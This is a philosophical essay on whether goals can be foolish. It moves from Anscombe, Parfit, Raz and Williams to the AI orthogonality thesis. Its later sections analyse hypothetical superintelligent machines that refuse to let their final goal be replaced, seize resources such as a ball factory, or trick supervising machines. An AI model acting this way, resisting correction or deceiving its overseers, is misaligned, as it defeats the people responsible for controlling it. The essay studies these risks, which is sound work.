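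Bradshaw and colleagues describe putting extrinsic goals first as universally harmful, which goes beyond the evidence. The 14 studies behind the figure of −0.22 had only 2,216 participants, and 13 of the studies included North American samples. No samples came from Western Europe, Africa or South America. The researchers say that the small number of studies limits their conclusions.

Correlations also don't show that the goals affect well-being. Unhappy or insecure people may turn to money and status in the hope of feeling better. Poverty might make people more anxious and more concerned with money, and the researchers mention earlier findings that the most materialistic adolescents were the poorest. They couldn't check whether poverty explained the link with ill-being, because the studies did not report participants' social and economic position in a usable way.

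The two things the studies compare, intrinsic goals and well-being, also overlap somewhat. The theory classes goals as intrinsic because pursuing them is supposed to satisfy basic psychological needs, and some of the studies counted the satisfaction of those needs as well-being.

Following people over time gives better evidence about cause and effect. Bradshaw and colleagues describe a 2009 study by Niemiec and colleagues, which found that students with intrinsic goals and students with extrinsic goals were about equally likely to have achieved them two years later. Only those who had achieved intrinsic goals were better off for it. This makes it less likely that people with extrinsic goals are worse off merely because they fail to achieve them. But nobody assigned the students their goals at random, so the two groups may have differed in other ways from the start.

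The goalkeeper could reasonably take all this as a mild reason to prefer the under-tens to a career as a television pundit, if fame attracts her to television. How much it should count depends on what she wants her evenings for. A nurse who volunteers in an epidemic may be exhausted and miserable for months, and score badly on every measure of well-being, and still have no reason to think she made the wrong choice.

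## Are some goals not worth pursuing, whatever the agent wants?

The nurse could be right that the epidemic was worth those months even if they brought her no pleasure and satisfied no desire she had before. That is easy to explain if some things are worth doing whatever anyone wants. Several philosophers have argued for this view by describing people who are coherent and well informed but still seem to have something wrong with their desires. The best-known examples, which serve different purposes, are a man who wants a saucer of mud, a man who turns on radios and a man who doesn't care what will happen to him on Tuesdays.

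### A saucer of mud

Scarlet's saucer of mud comes from Anscombe. She thinks we can keep asking a person what he wants a thing for, or what is desirable about it, until he gives a "desirability-characterisation", a description of the thing as good in some way. A man who wants mud might say that it soothes his burns or smells of the river where he grew up. After that, it makes no sense to ask "what for?" again. If he never gives such a description, she thinks we can't understand his claim to want the mud.

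Anscombe uses the case to show that wanting something involves seeing some good in it, a view philosophers call the guise of the good. If she is right, a chain of goals ends in something the person thinks good, even when it might seem to end in a bare desire, as when Hume's man says that he hates pain.

*On Desiring the Desirable* (2009) quotes a further condition, that the good the agent has in mind must really be "one of the many forms of good". For example, the agent may be wrong that mud soothes burns, but soothing burns must be good.

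This is a low standard. One of Anscombe's own examples is the statement that it befits a Nazi to spend his last hour exterminating Jews. Saying that it "befits" him ends the questions about what he wants it for, although she adds that we can still attack his reasoning. The madman with the nuclear button could meet the standard by saying that the explosions will be magnificent. So the saucer of mud example shows at most that a man who sees nothing good in mud doesn't really have mud as a goal, not that some goals are foolish.

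Lenman (2005), in *The Saucer of Mud, the Kudzu Vine and the Uxorious Cheetah*, doubts even this. He points out that "I want a fish" means one thing in a restaurant and another on a river bank. We work out which from our knowledge of what people usually want, and that knowledge doesn't help us interpret a request for mud. But if the man says he wants someone to bring him a saucer of mud and put it in his hands, we know exactly what he wants. We may not understand why he wants it, just as we might not understand a passenger who wanted the most uncomfortable seat on the plane, but he isn't talking nonsense.

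Lenman seems to be right. If the man guarded his mud and was upset when it dried out, it would be hard to deny that he wanted it.

### Turning on radios

Suppose people can want things in which they see no good. Warren Quinn's "Putting Rationality in Its Place" (1993) asks whether such a desire gives anyone a reason to act. Quinn imagines a man whose peculiar state makes him turn on any radio he finds switched off. The man doesn't want to hear music or the news, doesn't care whether the radio is tuned to a station, and sees nothing good about turning it on. Quinn thinks this state doesn't give him even a weak reason to turn the radio on.

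Quinn argues against the view that a desire can make an action reasonable merely by pushing a person towards it. He thinks a desire can make a choice rational only if the person also sees something good in what she wants. If the radio man has no reason to turn on a radio, he also has no reason to fetch a ladder to reach one on a high shelf. An instrumentalist who thinks every final goal gives the agent a reason to take the means to it has to disagree.

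Lenman replies that we shouldn't expect to understand reasons by studying one isolated desire. Someone might turn on a radio because he expects to enjoy the music. He wants to do things that will give him pleasure later, because he might come to regret a life without it. He also wants people to like him, and he knows they don't much like those who never have fun. As we add more of these details, it becomes harder to say what is missing from the story, even though it mentions only his desires and beliefs. Lenman thinks reasons come from stable, complicated patterns of desire like this one.

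This reply defends desire-based theories well, but it gives up the simplest of them. Hubin thought that even Scarlet's isolated wish for mud gave her some reason to pick it up. Lenman doubts that a creature which only ever wanted to eat plankton would form the concept of a reason. His view also puts no limit on what the desires in the pattern may be for, and a torturer can have a rich and stable set of desires too.

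### Agony on a Tuesday

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit describes a man who cares about his future pleasures and pains in the usual way, except those that will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. He knows that the agony will be just as bad on a Tuesday and that he will be the one who feels it, and he doesn't think Tuesdays are special. When Tuesday comes, he cares about what is happening to him as much as anyone would.

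Parfit concludes that a preference can be irrational even if it doesn't depend on a false belief. The man prefers the worse pain only because of the name of the day it falls on, which is no reason to prefer it. This challenges instrumentalism more directly than the saucer or the radios do. The man has an ordinary goal, avoiding pain, and his fault is to make an exception for one day of the week. Parfit also doesn't have to appeal to morality, since the man hurts only himself.

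Sharon Street replied in "In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference" (2009) that the case looks different once we describe it fully. According to *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), a blog post on her paper, she distinguishes two ways of understanding the man. In one, his preferences change at midnight and he spends Tuesday regretting what he arranged, so his earlier and later selves are effectively in conflict.

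Suppose the hospital has booked him in for a mildly painful operation on Wednesday. On Sunday he pays £50 to have an agonising one on Tuesday instead. On Tuesday morning he would pay £500 to go back to the original booking. If the hospital agrees, he has spent £550 to end up where he started. On Sunday he can foresee this, so he might lock up his money to stop himself from spending it on Tuesday.

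An instrumentalist can say that this man is in a terrible position without calling any of his preferences irrational. On both Sunday and Tuesday, he efficiently pursues what he wants at the time. A woman who sells her piano at thirty and buys it back at forty also loses money because her preferences changed, but that doesn't show she was irrational at either age.

In Parfit's example, the man does mind the pain when Tuesday comes. If his indifference instead lasted through Tuesday, so that he didn't mind the pain even while he felt it, it would be doubtful that he was in agony at all. People with a rare condition called pain asymbolia report feeling pain but aren't distressed by it, and it isn't obvious that they are irrational if they do little to avoid it.

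The blog post argues for a third interpretation, in which the man could scream and beg for the operation to stop but never regret choosing it, and would choose it again. His pain is real, and he isn't conflicted about the choice. If we still think he is making a mistake on Sunday, Street's two descriptions haven't explained the mistake away.

Street can answer that a man like this is so unlike us that we shouldn't trust our reaction to him. The warning is fair, because it is hard to imagine him without imagining an ordinary person who will be sorry on Tuesday. But describing him more fully can't settle the disagreement. Parfit thinks the man has a reason on Sunday to avoid Tuesday's agony simply because it will be agony. Street thinks he has a reason only if it follows from something he already values.

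### Making something one's goal

If Parfit is right, a person can have reasons that don't come from her goals. Raz (2005), in *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality*, makes a separate claim, that her goals give her no reasons of their own. On his view, making it his goal to kill someone gives a would-be murderer no reason to buy poison, not even a weak one that other reasons outweigh. The same applies to goals that are merely worthless.

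Raz thinks reasons come from the value of what we can do, such as listening to beautiful music, canoeing down the Colorado River or understanding Kant. Everyone has some reason to do such things, whether or not they are among her goals. He also describes Annabel, who cares only about her career and not at all about her two-year-old child. She still has a reason to feed the child, and therefore to buy food.

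Raz argues that deciding on a goal need not change your reasons for pursuing it. Suppose you can see only one of two films, they are equally worth seeing, and you decide on one. You may seem to have more reason now to buy a ticket for that film, but if deciding doesn't change your reasons, you still have as much reason to buy a ticket for the other one. Buying a ticket does change them, because you now have a better reason to see the film you have paid for. If you bought a ticket for the other film by mistake, you would have a reason to change your mind.

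Raz has more difficulty explaining why a person who ignores the means to her goal seems irrational. A murderer who plans a poisoning but neglects to buy poison is muddled, even though we are glad he doesn't buy it. Some philosophers say that reason forbids only the combination of intending an end and not taking the necessary means, so the murderer can comply by giving up the murder. Raz replies that the murderer could also comply by buying the poison. If he has a reason to avoid the combination, he has a reason to do anything that would avoid it, including buying poison.

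Raz's own explanation is that the murderer's mind isn't working properly. A clock that runs slow is faulty even if its owner has nowhere to be, and a person's thinking can likewise be faulty even when her goal isn't worth pursuing. Having a goal normally involves believing that it is worth having, so someone who does nothing to pursue it is failing to respond to what she takes to be a reason.

This explains how the murderer can be muddled even though it isn't true that he ought to have bought the poison. But Raz assumes from the start that some values give people reasons, and he says he doesn't argue directly for the claim that goals give no reasons. Someone who doubts that such values exist can still agree that the murderer has no good reason to kill, and explain this by what other people want.

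### Why anyone should take the means

In "The Normativity of Instrumental Reason" (1997), Christine Korsgaard argues that the requirement to take the means to our ends, which even instrumentalists accept, can't be the only requirement of practical reason.

Suppose a woman wants to learn Portuguese and believes she never will unless she studies tonight, but she watches television instead. If her goal is whatever she wants most, then her goal was to watch television, and she achieved it. We could have said the same whatever she did, so she could never have violated the demand to take the means to her goal, and a demand that nobody can violate doesn't guide anyone. To say that she failed, we have to suppose that she still has some reason to learn Portuguese even when she would rather watch television. Korsgaard concludes that instrumental rationality can't be the whole of practical rationality,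 because we also need something that gives us reason to pursue our ends.

She thinks that the claim comes from the agent, who commits herself to an end and must then treat the commitment as binding, so her argument doesn't lead straight to the kind of value Raz has in mind. Her view is a form of Kantian constructivism, which holds that moral reasons are rooted in our nature as rational agents and not in our desires, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* explains. Michael Smith also turns to the nature of agency in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, written thirty years after *The Moral Problem*. He says that his earlier account of how reason can criticise a person's final desires was wrong, and that the metaphysics of agency offers a more promising one.

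Korsgaard believes that a rational agent must also accept moral requirements, which would rule out the murderer's goal, but that claim needs further argument. If an end requires only a commitment, a person can commit herself to intercepting balls as easily as to learning Portuguese.

Korsgaard argues that because we ought to take the means to our ends, reason must make other demands on us as well. Finlay, in *Against All Reason?*, agrees that the first demand would need others to support it, but he doesn't believe in the others, so he rejects the first too. Finlay thinks this was the view of Hume, who wrote that "Reason is the discovery of truth or falshood". On this view, actions can't be contrary to reason because they are neither true nor false, so strictly speaking it isn't irrational even to ignore the means to one's own ends.

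Many philosophers consider this absurd, so Finlay tries to state the supposed demand precisely. He says people must be able to break it, and it must be so clearly reasonable that nobody could sensibly challenge it.

If rationality required people to do whatever is necessary to get what they want, a man who wants to give his wife a sapphire ring, and can get one only by stealing it, would have to steal it. The requirement must therefore let him give up the goal instead, so it might be to take the necessary means or stop wanting the end. But a person may long for world peace while believing that the only way to achieve it is to slaughter half the world's population. She isn't irrational to go on longing for it.

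The demand must therefore apply only to ends that a person has in a stronger sense than wanting them. But if having an end means pursuing it, it is hard to see how anyone could break the demand, because a person who refuses to take a step she thinks necessary has stopped pursuing the end. Finlay argues that no version of the demand meets both of his conditions.

We can test this with Raz's example of a woman who says that she has resolved to buy a certain car and knows that she must make an offer for it, but has no intention of ever making one. Raz thinks that something has gone wrong in her reasoning. Finlay could reply that she hasn't really resolved to buy the car, which seems as natural a description as Raz's. That reply is less natural for the woman learning Portuguese, who may still think of herself as a learner all evening and be ashamed of herself by bedtime. Finlay would have to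 say that she gave up her goal for a few hours, or never quite believed that working on it that night was essential.

If Finlay is right, the tennis player who volleys a ball that was going out breaks no rule of reason, but she has still made herself less likely to win the point. Wood can therefore keep the part of his reply about instrumental goals, as long as he uses "unintelligent relative to winning" to describe her chances, not to tell her what she ought to do.

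### What a person could come to want

Bernard Williams doesn't go as far as Hume. In "Internal and External Reasons" (1979), he argues that a person has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation from her existing motives could motivate her to do it. Those motives include her loyalties, projects and emotional habits as well as her desires. Sound deliberation corrects false beliefs, and can include imagining what an option would be like or making a vague goal more specific. So the goalkeeper could have had a reason to coach children before the idea occurred to her.

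Williams's main argument is that a person must be able to act on a reason for it to be a reason for her. Telling her that she has a reason can't explain her action unless something in her responds to it. If nothing in her would respond, however well she deliberated, he sees no difference between saying that she has a reason and saying that it would be better if she acted that way.

In a later essay, Williams considers a man who treats his wife badly and doesn't care. We can call the man selfish and brutal, and say that things would be better if he were nicer to her. But if no amount of sound deliberation would move him, Williams sees no need to add that he has a reason to be nicer.

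John McDowell replies that people sometimes come to see a reason without deliberating their way to it, through a good upbringing or something like a conversion. If the husband would be moved once he saw his wife's unhappiness properly, he may have had a reason all along, even though no argument could have taken him from his old motives to the new one. Williams could ask how we tell seeing it "properly" from merely changing. McDowell can answer only by relying on a view about what matters, which is what the two sides disagree about.

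Annabel is probably the hardest case for Williams. It sounds wrong to say that she has no reason to feed her child. Real parents who neglect their children usually have some motive from which they could come to care, so his theory implies that almost all of them have a reason to feed their children. But if we suppose that Annabel has no such motive, Williams must say that she is a terrible mother who has no reason to buy food, except to keep the child quiet or avoid being taken to court.

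Street accepts a similar conclusion about a much worse person, the ideally coherent Caligula imagined by the philosopher Allan Gibbard. This Caligula aims only to make other people suffer, and he has no false beliefs and no other values that conflict with this aim. On Street's view, a person's reasons for action follow from that person's own values together with the facts, so this Caligula has reason to torture people.

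On her view, the rest of us still have every reason to stop him, as we do with the madman. She also points out that he is very unlike a human being. The historical Caligula presumably wanted things like admiration and company, and might have found that his cruelty conflicted with them. When we feel that Caligula must have some reason to stop, we may be thinking of someone like that.

Street gives a further argument for accepting this result in "A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value" (2006). Evolution has greatly influenced what humans value. We care about our children, for instance, because our ancestors who did so left more descendants. If values exist independently of what anyone cares about, it would be a remarkable coincidence for this process to have led us to them. It is simpler to say that evolution favoured people who looked after their children, whether or not doing so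 was valuable, than to say that it favoured people who perceived the true values.

Someone who believes in independent values can reply that evolution also gave us the ability to reason, which we have used to discover many things that were no help to our ancestors, such as advanced mathematics, and that we may be able to discover values in the same way. That hope seems reasonable, but reasoning about values has to start from some judgements about what matters, and evolution influenced those too. Street's argument makes it harder to be sure that we have found independent values, though it doesn't prove that there are none. So the fact that Parfit's verdict seems obvious is weaker evidence that it is correct.

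### Intercepting balls for no further purpose

The radio man is much like Wood's machine. If we replace the radios with rolling balls, he is in a state that makes him intercept every ball he sees, although he sees nothing good in it. Quinn would say that this state gives him no reason to do it, and presumably that the machine has none either. Lenman, who defends a desire-based view, could say nearly the same, because a machine with a single goal is like his plankton-eater. On either view, the machine may not have reasons for anything, so saying that it has no reason to intercept the ball doesn't mean that it ought to do something else.

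The retired goalkeeper is different, because she enjoys the dive and the feel of the ball in her gloves. That would satisfy Anscombe. Raz could say that this kind of play has value, so she had a reason to do it before she made it her goal, and people who have never touched a football have a reason too. Williams would say that she has a reason because she enjoys it, and that someone who could never come to enjoy it may have none. On Finlay's reading of Hume, her goal is neither reasonable nor unreasonable.

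So someone can believe in independent values without calling the goalkeeper's goal of intercepting balls foolish. Raz allows that a person can spend her free time on one worthwhile thing rather than another, such as reading Thomas Hardy instead of Joseph Conrad, without going wrong. A critic has a stronger case if the goalkeeper leaves a child unfed to stop one more shot, or looks forward to agony for the sake of an extra save, because she then gives intercepting balls more importance than it has.

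Rawls's man who counts blades of grass might be making a mistake of this kind, if his life could have contained something better. Raz's view at least allows that criticism, but it doesn't specify how much better the alternatives would have to be.

### Whether value can replace the higher goal

If everyone alive came to share the madman's wish for nuclear war, and wanted it above all else, no one would have a goal that superseded it. If nuclear war would still be a bad goal, the relative-judgement reply is false as Wood stated it, because a goal can be bad without another goal superseding it.

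Wood could try to repair the reply by saying that everybody ought to have the goal of pursuing what is valuable, and that this goal supersedes all others. But nobody in this example has that goal, and to explain why everybody ought to have it, we would have to say that some things are valuable. We would then be judging the war by what is valuable, and calling that a goal would add nothing. The repair also gives up the reply's attractive explanation of how people could disagree about whether a goal was stupid, which was that they were judging it by different goals.

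The reply is still partly right, since we judge the war by a standard outside it. But that standard, like musical talent in Chang's piano competition, doesn't have to be anyone's goal, so we can judge the war without a higher goal.

Failing to meet a standard doesn't by itself give someone a reason to change. Lenman discusses Judith Jarvis Thomson's example of kudzu, an invasive vine that hardly anyone wants in good health. People who want one at all want it weak and stunted, so that it won't do much damage. Whether the vine is healthy seems independent of what anybody wants, although Lenman thinks desire-based theories may be able to explain even this. But the vine's poor health gives the gardener no reason to feed it. To find fault with the madman, we need a value that gives him a reason not to press the button, and Williams and Street deny that any value could do so without support from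 his own motives.

Raz's account of goals suggests that the madman might have failed to understand what is worth having. On this account, having a goal normally involves believing that it is worth having, so he probably believes this about nuclear war. If some things really are worth having and others aren't, that belief can be false, as the woman's belief about the bottle of petrol was. "Stupid" would then be a fair word for his goal, even though nothing he wants ranks above it. But Raz allows that people can pursue things against their better judgement, and a madman who knew that the war was worthless and wanted it anyway would not be making this mistake. Nor is the ball-catching machine, which has no beliefs about what is worth having.

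## Would a highly intelligent agent give up a foolish goal?

Suppose an engineer gave Wood's machine a far better mind than any human has but left it with the goal of intercepting balls. It could read and understand everything ever written about what is worth doing. The commenter of 2008 thought that better minds are better at working out which goals to pursue, which suggests that the machine would find something better to do. If so, a critic can infer that a being devoted only to intercepting balls is not very intelligent.

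Much of the recent argument about this question comes from people who study the risks of artificial intelligence. If great intelligence led agents to give up foolish goals, nobody would have to fear a highly intelligent machine with a terrible goal.

### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom (2012) named the orthogonality thesis in *The Superintelligent Will*, where he compares intelligence and final goals to the perpendicular axes of a graph. He claims that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go with "more or less any final goal". For example, a brilliant machine might want only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, much as Rawls's man wants only to count blades of grass.

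Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends. The words "more or less" in his thesis allow for some exceptions. A very simple system might not have enough memory for very complex motives, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid and could rewrite itself would not stay intelligent for long.

Miles defends the thesis by arguing that a terminal goal can't be stupid, but Bostrom doesn't need that argument. Hume's view that beliefs can't motivate anyone without a desire would help Bostrom, because an agent could then learn any fact without acquiring a new goal, but he doesn't need that view either. Even if Hume is wrong, an agent's desire for paperclips might override any motivation from its beliefs about goodness. Or the agent might become extremely intelligent without ever forming such beliefs.

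Bostrom says only that Parfit's man, who chooses agony because it falls on a Tuesday, could be excellent at predicting and planning. He takes no position on whether the choice is irrational, so someone who believes in objective value can accept the thesis too.

Bostrom leaves the ability to judge goals out of his definition of intelligence, and a critic could object to this. He leaves it out because he wants to know what powerful systems would do, and a system could be powerful without being fully rational.

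### Possible, buildable and uncorrelated

*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a forum post, criticizes people for arguing that a highly intelligent agent with bad goals is possible and then treating such agents as likely. There are three separate claims here: that these agents are possible, that people could build them, and that goals and intelligence are uncorrelated. Bostrom's thesis is the first claim. He says in a note that it doesn't imply that giving a superintelligent machine a chosen goal would be easy, though he thinks a simple goal like calculating the digits of pi would probably be easier to build in than human values.

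In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong says the thesis is false if taken literally, and defends a narrower version. He excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, such as wanting to be much less efficient. He also excludes goals so complex that they would cripple the agent, for instance if it needed twenty years to check what its goal was.

Armstrong argues that agents with the remaining goals are possible, starting with AIXI, a theoretical agent that pursues whatever reward it receives about as well as any agent could. No computer could run AIXI, but we can imagine asking something like it to design the most effective real machine for a given goal. Armstrong says this machine would be an intelligent agent with that goal. Anyone who denies that such an agent could exist must also say that a human society would fail to build one even if it desperately wanted to and had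 a million years to try.

The argument must also be limited to goals that take intelligence to pursue well, because the most effective machine for an easy goal may not be intelligent. For example, a shelf might be the best machine for keeping the sand in a sealed jar still. Intercepting as many balls as possible, everywhere and forever, would take a lot of intelligence.

Armstrong doesn't claim to have proved that people could build these agents, which is a separate question. He points out that some designs keep the goal in its own component, so an engineer could replace it. He also suggests building a single system in which one part acts as a gunman and another as his victim, because a man with a gun to his head will work hard at almost anything the gunman asks and is still as clever as before.

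Armstrong's most interesting argument about machines far more intelligent than we are involves an oracle, a superintelligent system that only answers questions. We could connect one to a machine of human-level intelligence that wants to intercept balls. The machine asks how many balls it would intercept if it waited at the bottom of a hill, and the oracle predicts 40. The oracle predicts 300 if the machine builds a long funnel and two million if it takes over a ball factory, so the machine takes over the factory. The combined system is superintelligent and still wants only to intercept balls.

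This argument is persuasive if an oracle is possible. Someone who thinks that great intelligence brings good goals will doubt that it is, since she thinks the oracle might refuse to help. Armstrong replies that any superintelligent agent must be able to predict the results of its actions, and it would be strange if this ability worked only for certain goals. He admits that another of his proposals, to have a committee of human-level machines supervise the superintelligent one, would fail if the superintelligent machine could trick them all.

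Yudkowsky and Nate Soares defend the thesis in *Orthogonality*, a page on the website for their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They imagine someone who must sell tiny titanium cubes to feed his family. He won't stop making them just because they bore him. Another mind could do the same calculations about how to make cubes and take whatever action produces the most cubes. It might do very well in an ethics exam, but its answers would have no effect on what it did.

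If the price of cubes collapsed, the man would stop making them, because he judges cubes by how well they feed his family. The other mind has no such higher goal, so it would have no reason to stop. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude only that a mind like this is possible. They say that the thesis doesn't cover how hard it would be to instil any particular goal, and that every method of training an AI makes some goals easier to instil than others.

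The critic who infers a weak mind from a foolish goal doesn't have to deny any of this, because she needs only a correlation. Suppose half of a large group of agents are highly intelligent. One in a thousand of these wants only to intercept balls, compared with one in ten of the rest. If we pick an agent at random and find that it wants only to intercept balls, there is about a 1% chance that it is highly intelligent. Intelligent agents with this goal are possible in this group, and the goal is still strong evidence of a weak mind. (We would change our minds if we watched the agent outwit a team of engineers.)

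Nobody knows how often intelligence and good goals go together. Armstrong notes that brilliant scientists have ranged from the humane, like Darwin, to the vindictive, like Newton, and that a few did evil things. He offers this as a hint that intelligence has little effect on ethics, but hand-picked examples can't show whether the two are correlated. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) states the thesis more cautiously, as the claim that an agent's intelligence doesn't guarantee any particular final goal. That could be true even if intelligence and good goals usually went together.

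The way agents come into existence could also make intelligence and goals correlate. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls the paperclip scenario highly unrealistic because it assumes that intelligence and values are completely separate. In living things they evolved together, since what an animal learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a forum post, accepts that almost any combination of intelligence and goals is logically possible but argues that competition favours agents whose goals involve becoming more intelligent and keeping their options open. Its author doesn't expect those agents to share human morality.

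Even if competition works this way, it need not lead any agent to give up its goal. An agent that cares only about balls might lose to its rivals without ever reconsidering its goal, just as the company with the ball-catching robot might go bankrupt while still believing in the robot.

### Judging a new goal by the old one

Suppose someone offers to replace the machine's goal of intercepting balls with the goal of tending a garden. The machine is intelligent enough to consider the offer. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, explains why it would probably refuse, using an AI that wants paperclips. Applied to our machine, the reasoning goes as follows:

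1. To choose between the goals, the machine needs a standard for comparing them.
2. It hasn't changed its goal yet, so its standard is still the number of balls it intercepts.
3. It therefore asks whether it would intercept more balls by keeping its goal or by changing it.
4. If it keeps its goal, it expects to intercept 1,000 balls this year. As a gardener it would stop perhaps ten that were about to hit the roses.
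5. It refuses the offer.

More intelligence wouldn't change the result, because it would only help the machine predict how badly a gardener would neglect the balls. *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?* compares this to a footballer who wants her team to win. If she stopped wanting that, her team would be less likely to win, since she might join the other side.

Bostrom calls this tendency goal-content integrity and says it applies only to final goals. An intelligent agent will often change its instrumental goals as it learns more. If the machine had been intercepting balls only to protect the roses, it would stop as soon as someone built a wall to shield them.

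There are exceptions even for final goals. Häggström imagines that a more powerful AI captures the paperclip maximiser and orders it to make the preservation of ecosystems its goal. If it agrees, its captor will build and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips. If it refuses, the captor will destroy it, along with every paperclip it finds. The paperclip maximiser agrees, because agreeing leads to more paperclips. (Some theories of decision-making would have it resist, partly because an agent that never gives in is a poor target for blackmail.)

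Bostrom describes several other reasons an agent might change its final goal. It might adopt the final goal of keeping its promises if others could check that it had adopted this goal and would then trust it. It might also change its goal because others wanted it to.

An agent might also delete part of a goal because the memory it occupies would be more useful for something else. Suppose our machine has a long set of instructions about what to do with glass balls, and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that it will ever need them. If it did, the instructions would help it intercept 100 more balls, so they are worth 0.1 of a ball on average. If the memory they occupy could help it intercept five more ordinary balls, it should delete the instructions.

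None of these cases involves a machine changing its goal because the goal is foolish. That might happen in another case Bostrom mentions, where an agent has a goal about its own goals, such as becoming an agent motivated by compassion. This is close to what Frankfurt called a second-order volition. Such an agent could realize that its devotion to balls left no room for compassion, and give up that devotion. But it would be judging one of its goals by another, as Wood said.

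The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a superintelligent paperclip maximiser couldn't see that preserving ecosystems is a better goal. Häggström answered that if it did, its goal must always have been something like making paperclips until it found a worthier goal, not simply maximising paperclips. This answer makes it true by definition that a paperclip maximiser never gives up its goal for a better one, so it leaves open whether highly intelligent agents will have such fixed goals. Häggström admits later in the paper that his reply is somewhat circular.

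Southan, Ward and Semler, in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that instrumental rationality requires an agent to take the means to the goals it has, but not to keep those goals. An agent that gives up a goal no longer has it, so it isn't failing to take the means to any goal it has. If the ball-catching machine became a gardener, it would ignore the balls, but it would no longer be aiming to intercept them.

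Häggström could reply that the machine still has the old goal when it decides whether to change it. If engineers built it to choose whatever leads to the most interceptions, it will refuse to change, whether or not rationality requires it to refuse. But Southan and her colleagues may be right that we can't predict this refusal from the machine's rationality alone, because it depends on how the machine makes decisions.

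People give up final goals quite often, but Dung suggests that a machine's final goal may be more like a basic human drive, such as the drive for food, which people don't give up after reflection. Häggström thinks people change their goals because they are confused about what they want, and that a machine that knew exactly what it wanted would be steadfast rather than narrow-minded. He compares its dedication to that of a drug addict who robs his mother to pay for heroin.

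That comparison works for Frankfurt's wanton, who doesn't care which of his desires wins, but not for an addict who hates what he is doing to his mother. Bostrom mentions that people often don't know precisely what their final goals are, which may explain why the retired goalkeeper took some time to realise that she missed the crowd. The argument for refusing a new goal is strongest for an agent with one clear goal. A highly intelligent agent with many vague, conflicting goals might revise them much as the goalkeeper did.

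### Whether a general intelligence would look further

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, think that people who warn about AI use "intelligence" in two senses. They reconstruct the usual argument with two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be beyond human control. The second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. The conclusion is that superintelligent AI could wipe us out.

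According to Müller and Cannon, the premise about control is plausible if intelligence is a general ability like ours, only greater, while the premise about goals is plausible if intelligence is merely skill at finding means to a given goal. If the two premises use "intelligence" in different senses, the conclusion doesn't follow.

They compare the two kinds of intelligence to a foot soldier and a general. The soldier looks for good ways to carry out his orders, while the general has to keep working out what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. They also describe an adult playing chess with a young child. The adult sees that the point is for both of them to have fun, so she may let the child win.

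A chess computer that considers only moves on the board isn't much of a threat. To become dangerous, it must look beyond the board and notice, for example, that it can't win if someone switches it off. Müller and Cannon ask why, if it can work out that killing its opponents would help it win, it can't also work out that some things matter more than winning. They think any line between these two thoughts is arbitrary.

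Müller and Cannon consider a reply almost the same as Wood's, that an agent can't compare two final goals without a "superior goal" that makes one of them better. On this view, reflecting on final goals isn't part of intelligence. Müller and Cannon object that people who warn about AI haven't stated this assumption or done much to justify it. They add that if it were true, nobody could discuss whether human extinction would be worse than survival.

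Häggström calls that a straw man, since he is very sceptical of objective morality yet argues about ethics almost every day. His main answer is that a thought can be accessible to a machine in two senses: the machine may be able to consider whether the thought is true, or it may also be able to conclude that it is. A superintelligent machine can consider anything we can, but the more intelligent it is, the less likely it is to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese, because that is false.

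He says the same about the thought that killing all humans has negative utility. For a machine that wants only to win at Go, a board game, "negative utility" means winning fewer games. If killing everyone wouldn't make it win fewer games, the thought is false, and an intelligent machine won't believe it.

This shows that a machine could consider other goals and still reject them, judging them by its own goal. But it answers Müller and Cannon only if "better" and "worse" must mean better and worse for the machine's goal. They presumably meant that some goals are better than others regardless of what anyone wants. Whether a highly intelligent machine would conclude this depends partly on whether it is true, and Häggström accepts that the argument leads to that question.

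One could also agree with Müller and Cannon that the machine lacks something important, but call it something other than intelligence. *Architectural Wisdom* (2026) uses "intelligence" for pursuing a goal well and "wisdom" for asking whether the goal is worth pursuing. By these definitions, a machine that never asked could still be brilliant, but it would lack wisdom. "Unwise" may be closer than "unintelligent" to what the critic of the ball-catching machine meant, but she would still have to explain what makes a goal worth pursuing.

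### Finding a moral truth and being moved by it

Moral realists believe that some things are right or wrong whatever anyone thinks. Some of them expect a superintelligent machine to discover these truths, as it would discover truths in physics, and to give up a terrible goal as a result. Häggström points out that this would happen only if moral truths exist, the machine can find them, and knowing them makes it act on them.

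*The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true*, a forum post, puts the probability of moral realism at about 85%. But even if moral realism is true, a superintelligent machine might not find the moral truths, or might not act on them. If we are 90% sure that it would find them and 40% sure that it would then act on them, the chance that moral realism is true and the machine finds the moral truths and acts on them is 0.85 × 0.9 × 0.4, or about 31%.

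Moral internalism is the claim that moral judgements necessarily motivate people. Dung cites a 2020 survey of philosophers in which 65% of specialists in the nature of ethics accepted or leaned towards realism. Only 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism, and 45% favoured its opposite. If views on realism and internalism were unrelated, about 27% would hold both. Dung thinks that realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so the actual figure is probably lower.

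He also argues that internalism wouldn't help. A professor of moral philosophy might give excellent advice about right and wrong but not care about either. Internalists don't usually deny that such a person could exist, but they say that she isn't sincerely judging anything to be wrong, perhaps because she uses the word only to report what other people call wrong. A superintelligent machine could likewise say that killing is wrong and then turn everyone into paperclips. Internalism would imply only that the machine hadn't made a genuine moral judgement.

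A realist could answer that the machine has then failed to understand something so important that it isn't superintelligent. That would let the critic say what someone with a terrible goal has failed to understand, which she has needed to do since the case of the madman. But Dung thinks the machine lacks motivation, not intelligence. It could still predict what people would call wrong, explain why, and plan around their objections. Even if it also lacked some deeper understanding, it would be no less able to reach its goal.

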